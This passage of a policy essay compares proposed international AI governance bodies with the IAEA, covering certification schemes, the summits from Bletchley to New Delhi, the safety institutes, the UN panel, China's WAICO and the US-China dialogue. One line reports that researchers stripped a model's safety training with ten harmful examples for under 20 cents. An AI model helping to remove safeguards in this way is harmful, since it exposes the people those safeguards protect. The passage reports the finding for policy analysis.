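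Hatz thinks the agency would most likely begin with American allies and without China. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. He cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to an agency whose members decide who may buy advanced chips.

### An agency that only certifies

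In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries' rules and enforcement instead of inspecting individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI in uncertified countries. Its models include ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Belfield thinks this proposal differs from his own in degree, since a certifier might also look at particular projects.

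A body that only certified countries would have no aid programme or earlier advice to defend, so it could fail a country without damaging its own work. By contrast, the IAEA department that reviews a newcomer's nuclear preparations also helps with them. The import ban would also give countries a reason to comply without the agency having to supply anything.

Certification would disadvantage countries with little AI industry, which would have to pay for regulators and audits to keep access to markets they already have. Wasil and colleagues point out that both the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, use assistance to encourage membership. A certificate would also cover a country's regulations rather than individual models, so a dangerous model could still come from a country with good rules.

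### From the Bletchley summit to New Delhi

The first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, was explicitly about safety. The United States and China both supported its declaration, which said that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments planned to identify the levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies on how they would respond as their models became more capable.

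The agenda then broadened. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes, only one of which covered trust, safety and security. The others were public goods, work, culture and global governance. Belfield writes that Anne Bouverot, the summit's organiser, wanted it to launch a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world AI organisation to set binding standards. India named its February 2026 summit after the "impact" of AI.

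The broader agenda gave countries without frontier companies more reason to attend, but it left less room for the risks that had prompted the first meeting. There was no permanent staff to keep those risks on the agenda. Each host has supplied the secretariat and shaped the programme, so the balance between promotion and safety has changed with the host. Belfield recommends a permanent secretariat, which could at least check whether the sixteen companies kept their promises.

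### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, brings together government bodies that test advanced models or study their risks. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for an organisation based in China, describes the network's work as joint testing and safety evaluation. The network does not distribute chips or run an aid programme, so it comes closest of the bodies considered here to working only on safety.

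Its members have nevertheless moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. New names do not necessarily change the tests, and a narrower focus on security might improve them, but the American name now includes innovation as well as standards.

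Both institutes also belong to departments with an interest in the industry's growth. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, and the British one part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A network with no promotional task of its own may therefore still come under pressure through its members to promote AI, much as the IAEA does through its Board.

### The UN scientific panel and global dialogue

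In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss the report and compare policies. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

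The panel is to assess both the opportunities and the risks of AI, but it has no AI programme to promote and cannot tell governments what to do. Its closest nuclear equivalent is UNSCEAR. The dialogue has a more mixed mandate, because the resolution also links it to development goals and to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

The UN handles most direct promotion of AI outside its scientific panel. The World Internet Conference lists a separate General Assembly resolution on building countries' AI capacity and a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary funding for it. This separation should make it easier for the panel to report bad news. However, the panel reviews published research and has no power to inspect companies. It also covers only non-military uses, so it could not examine a military accident.

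### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) resembles the early IAEA most closely. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is meant to promote international cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its stated purpose therefore includes safety, which Article II of the IAEA Statute does not mention.

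The practical tasks are mostly promotional. The RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI among the aims, along with safe and trustworthy systems. It gives the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. The Russian business site Klerk adds joint research, education and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Neither list includes testing dangerous models or inspecting developers. Technical standards could cover safety, but many exist only to make different companies' products work together.

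The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. The offer closely resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation, except that it came from the host government. Xi also called for human control of AI and objected to countries defining national security too broadly, a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

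Waico's members include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no country from the G7 or the EU joined the original 29. By November Waico had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

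At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models, and complained about technological restrictions. It also proposed a department for AI ethics, which some other members welcomed (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Such a department would give safety slightly more weight in WAICO's work. Its effect would depend largely on whether it could criticise a Chinese model, since China founded and hosts the organisation and has by far the strongest AI companies of any member.

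### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It covers both the risks and the benefits of AI, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

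Almost all the work that officials have described since then concerns safety. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

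Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would be (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). That week he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so he evidently prefers a deal between two governments to an international agency.

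Nuclear history suggests that the warning channel will be easier to set up than the exchange on testing. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might also reveal to the other side how to carry one out.

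### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

#### Something scarce to offer

An AI agency would need to offer something that countries could not easily get elsewhere. Advanced chips look suitable because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear export controls cover. Computing power is also concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

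But the agency would not own the chips. The United States prefers to decide for itself who gets them, as did the suppliers of nuclear material who bypassed the IAEA. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). An agency could promise chips in return for compliance only if the United States agreed to follow its findings, even those in favour of a rival.

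Scarcity may not last either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, and smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about eight months. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen about 40-fold a year on mid-range tests. Training a new frontier model remains extremely expensive, so chips could still be useful in bargaining with the few countries that want to train one.

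#### Companies hold the technology

Governments built the first nuclear industries and still own or license every power reactor, but Belfield expects frontier AI to involve only five to ten of the world's largest companies. An agreement between states would therefore work only if governments could make those companies open their models and data centres to outsiders. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar fears.

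Private companies also weaken the case for an AI agency with a mandate to promote the technology. The IAEA's founders could argue that poor countries would not get reactors or radiotherapy without public help. Frontier AI companies already raise huge sums and advertise their own products, so an agency that promoted frontier development would add little. Helping countries that lack suitable computers use AI in their hospitals is a better use of public money, and it doesn't require the agency to campaign for larger models.

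#### No accepted measure of danger

Radiation protection has a common unit of dose and widely accepted limits. AI has neither, so regulators often use the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of danger. Belfield says the thresholds in different countries are all around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. However, the EU's AI Act sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup>, ten times lower. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the 10<sup>26</sup> one.

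The size of a training run can also fail to show how dangerous a model is. Gomes reports that researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. AI inspectors have no single measurement comparable to a nuclear inspector's measurement of uranium enrichment. An agency might still agree on particular requirements, such as protecting models from theft, before it had a general safety standard.

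If the rules are vague, the people who apply them have more discretion, and a duty to promote AI can influence their judgement more. A dual mandate could therefore do more harm in an AI agency than it does at the IAEA.

#### Nobody has the job of counting victims

Scientists can measure the contamination after a reactor accident, but an AI incident might leave no such trace. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, investigators would have to work out whether the criminals could have carried out the attack without it. The best evidence might be in the developer's private logs.

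Existing counts of AI incidents are crude. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD database in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database relies largely on news reports, so some of the rise must reflect growing interest in AI.

None of these bodies has a clear duty to estimate the harm from a particular incident. The UN panel reviews research that others have published, and the US-China channel is for warnings between the two governments. After a serious incident, the first estimate would probably come from the company responsible or a government that wanted to protect it.

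### Design choices and their costs

Founders of an AI agency could avoid some of the IAEA's difficulties by writing protections into the new agency's treaty, since members would find them hard to add later.

The simplest way for an international AI body to manage a mixed mandate is to separate the budgets. Compulsory dues could pay for testing and inspection, while another fund paid for training and computing power in poorer countries. Donors could then choose what assistance to support without also choosing which safety work went ahead. Separation would mainly disadvantage poorer members, who at the IAEA have made assistance grow along with safeguards. A fee on large training runs would provide steadier income than government dues, but it would make the inspectors' budget depend on the growth of the industry they inspected.

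Separate budgets would not help much if one person still controlled both programmes. The head of safety could report directly to the governing board and publish findings without the director's approval. In a crisis, though, the director and the head of safety might contradict each other in public. The agency should also have one group of staff help a country write its AI rules and another review them, which would be expensive while few people know how to test frontier models.

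An outside assessor could estimate the harm after an incident. It would need the right to see company logs, a small permanent staff and the freedom to publish its own summary. The UN panel could perhaps appoint one if governments widened its mandate. Companies would have to disclose trade secrets to another organisation, and some details would have to stay secret so that other attackers could not copy the method. The assessor might also take months to reach a figure, and journalists would use other estimates in the meantime.

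Rules on press statements would address press releases that are more reassuring than the reports behind them. The agency would have to give the full range of any estimate of harm and state whom the estimate covered. When it announced that a model had passed a review, it would have to list what the reviewers had not examined. These rules would make statements longer and slower to produce, which could be dangerous while an attack was still spreading. The agency could exempt urgent warnings and apply the rules only to estimates of harm and assurances of safety.

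The IAEA's site review in Belarus left out important questions. The AI agency could refuse to conduct such partial reviews and set a minimum list of tests for every frontier model. Some developers would then refuse to take part, and the agency would learn nothing about their models. Until governments were willing to make the full list compulsory, it might be better to accept partial reviews and publish what they leave out.

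A more drastic choice is to leave promotion out of the agency and let the UN's capacity-building programmes or WAICO provide assistance. Many countries would then have little reason to join. This would matter less now than it would have for the IAEA in 1957, because very few countries can train a frontier model and a testing agency could start with those. If training became cheap enough for many more countries, the agency would need them as members and would have to give them a reason to join.
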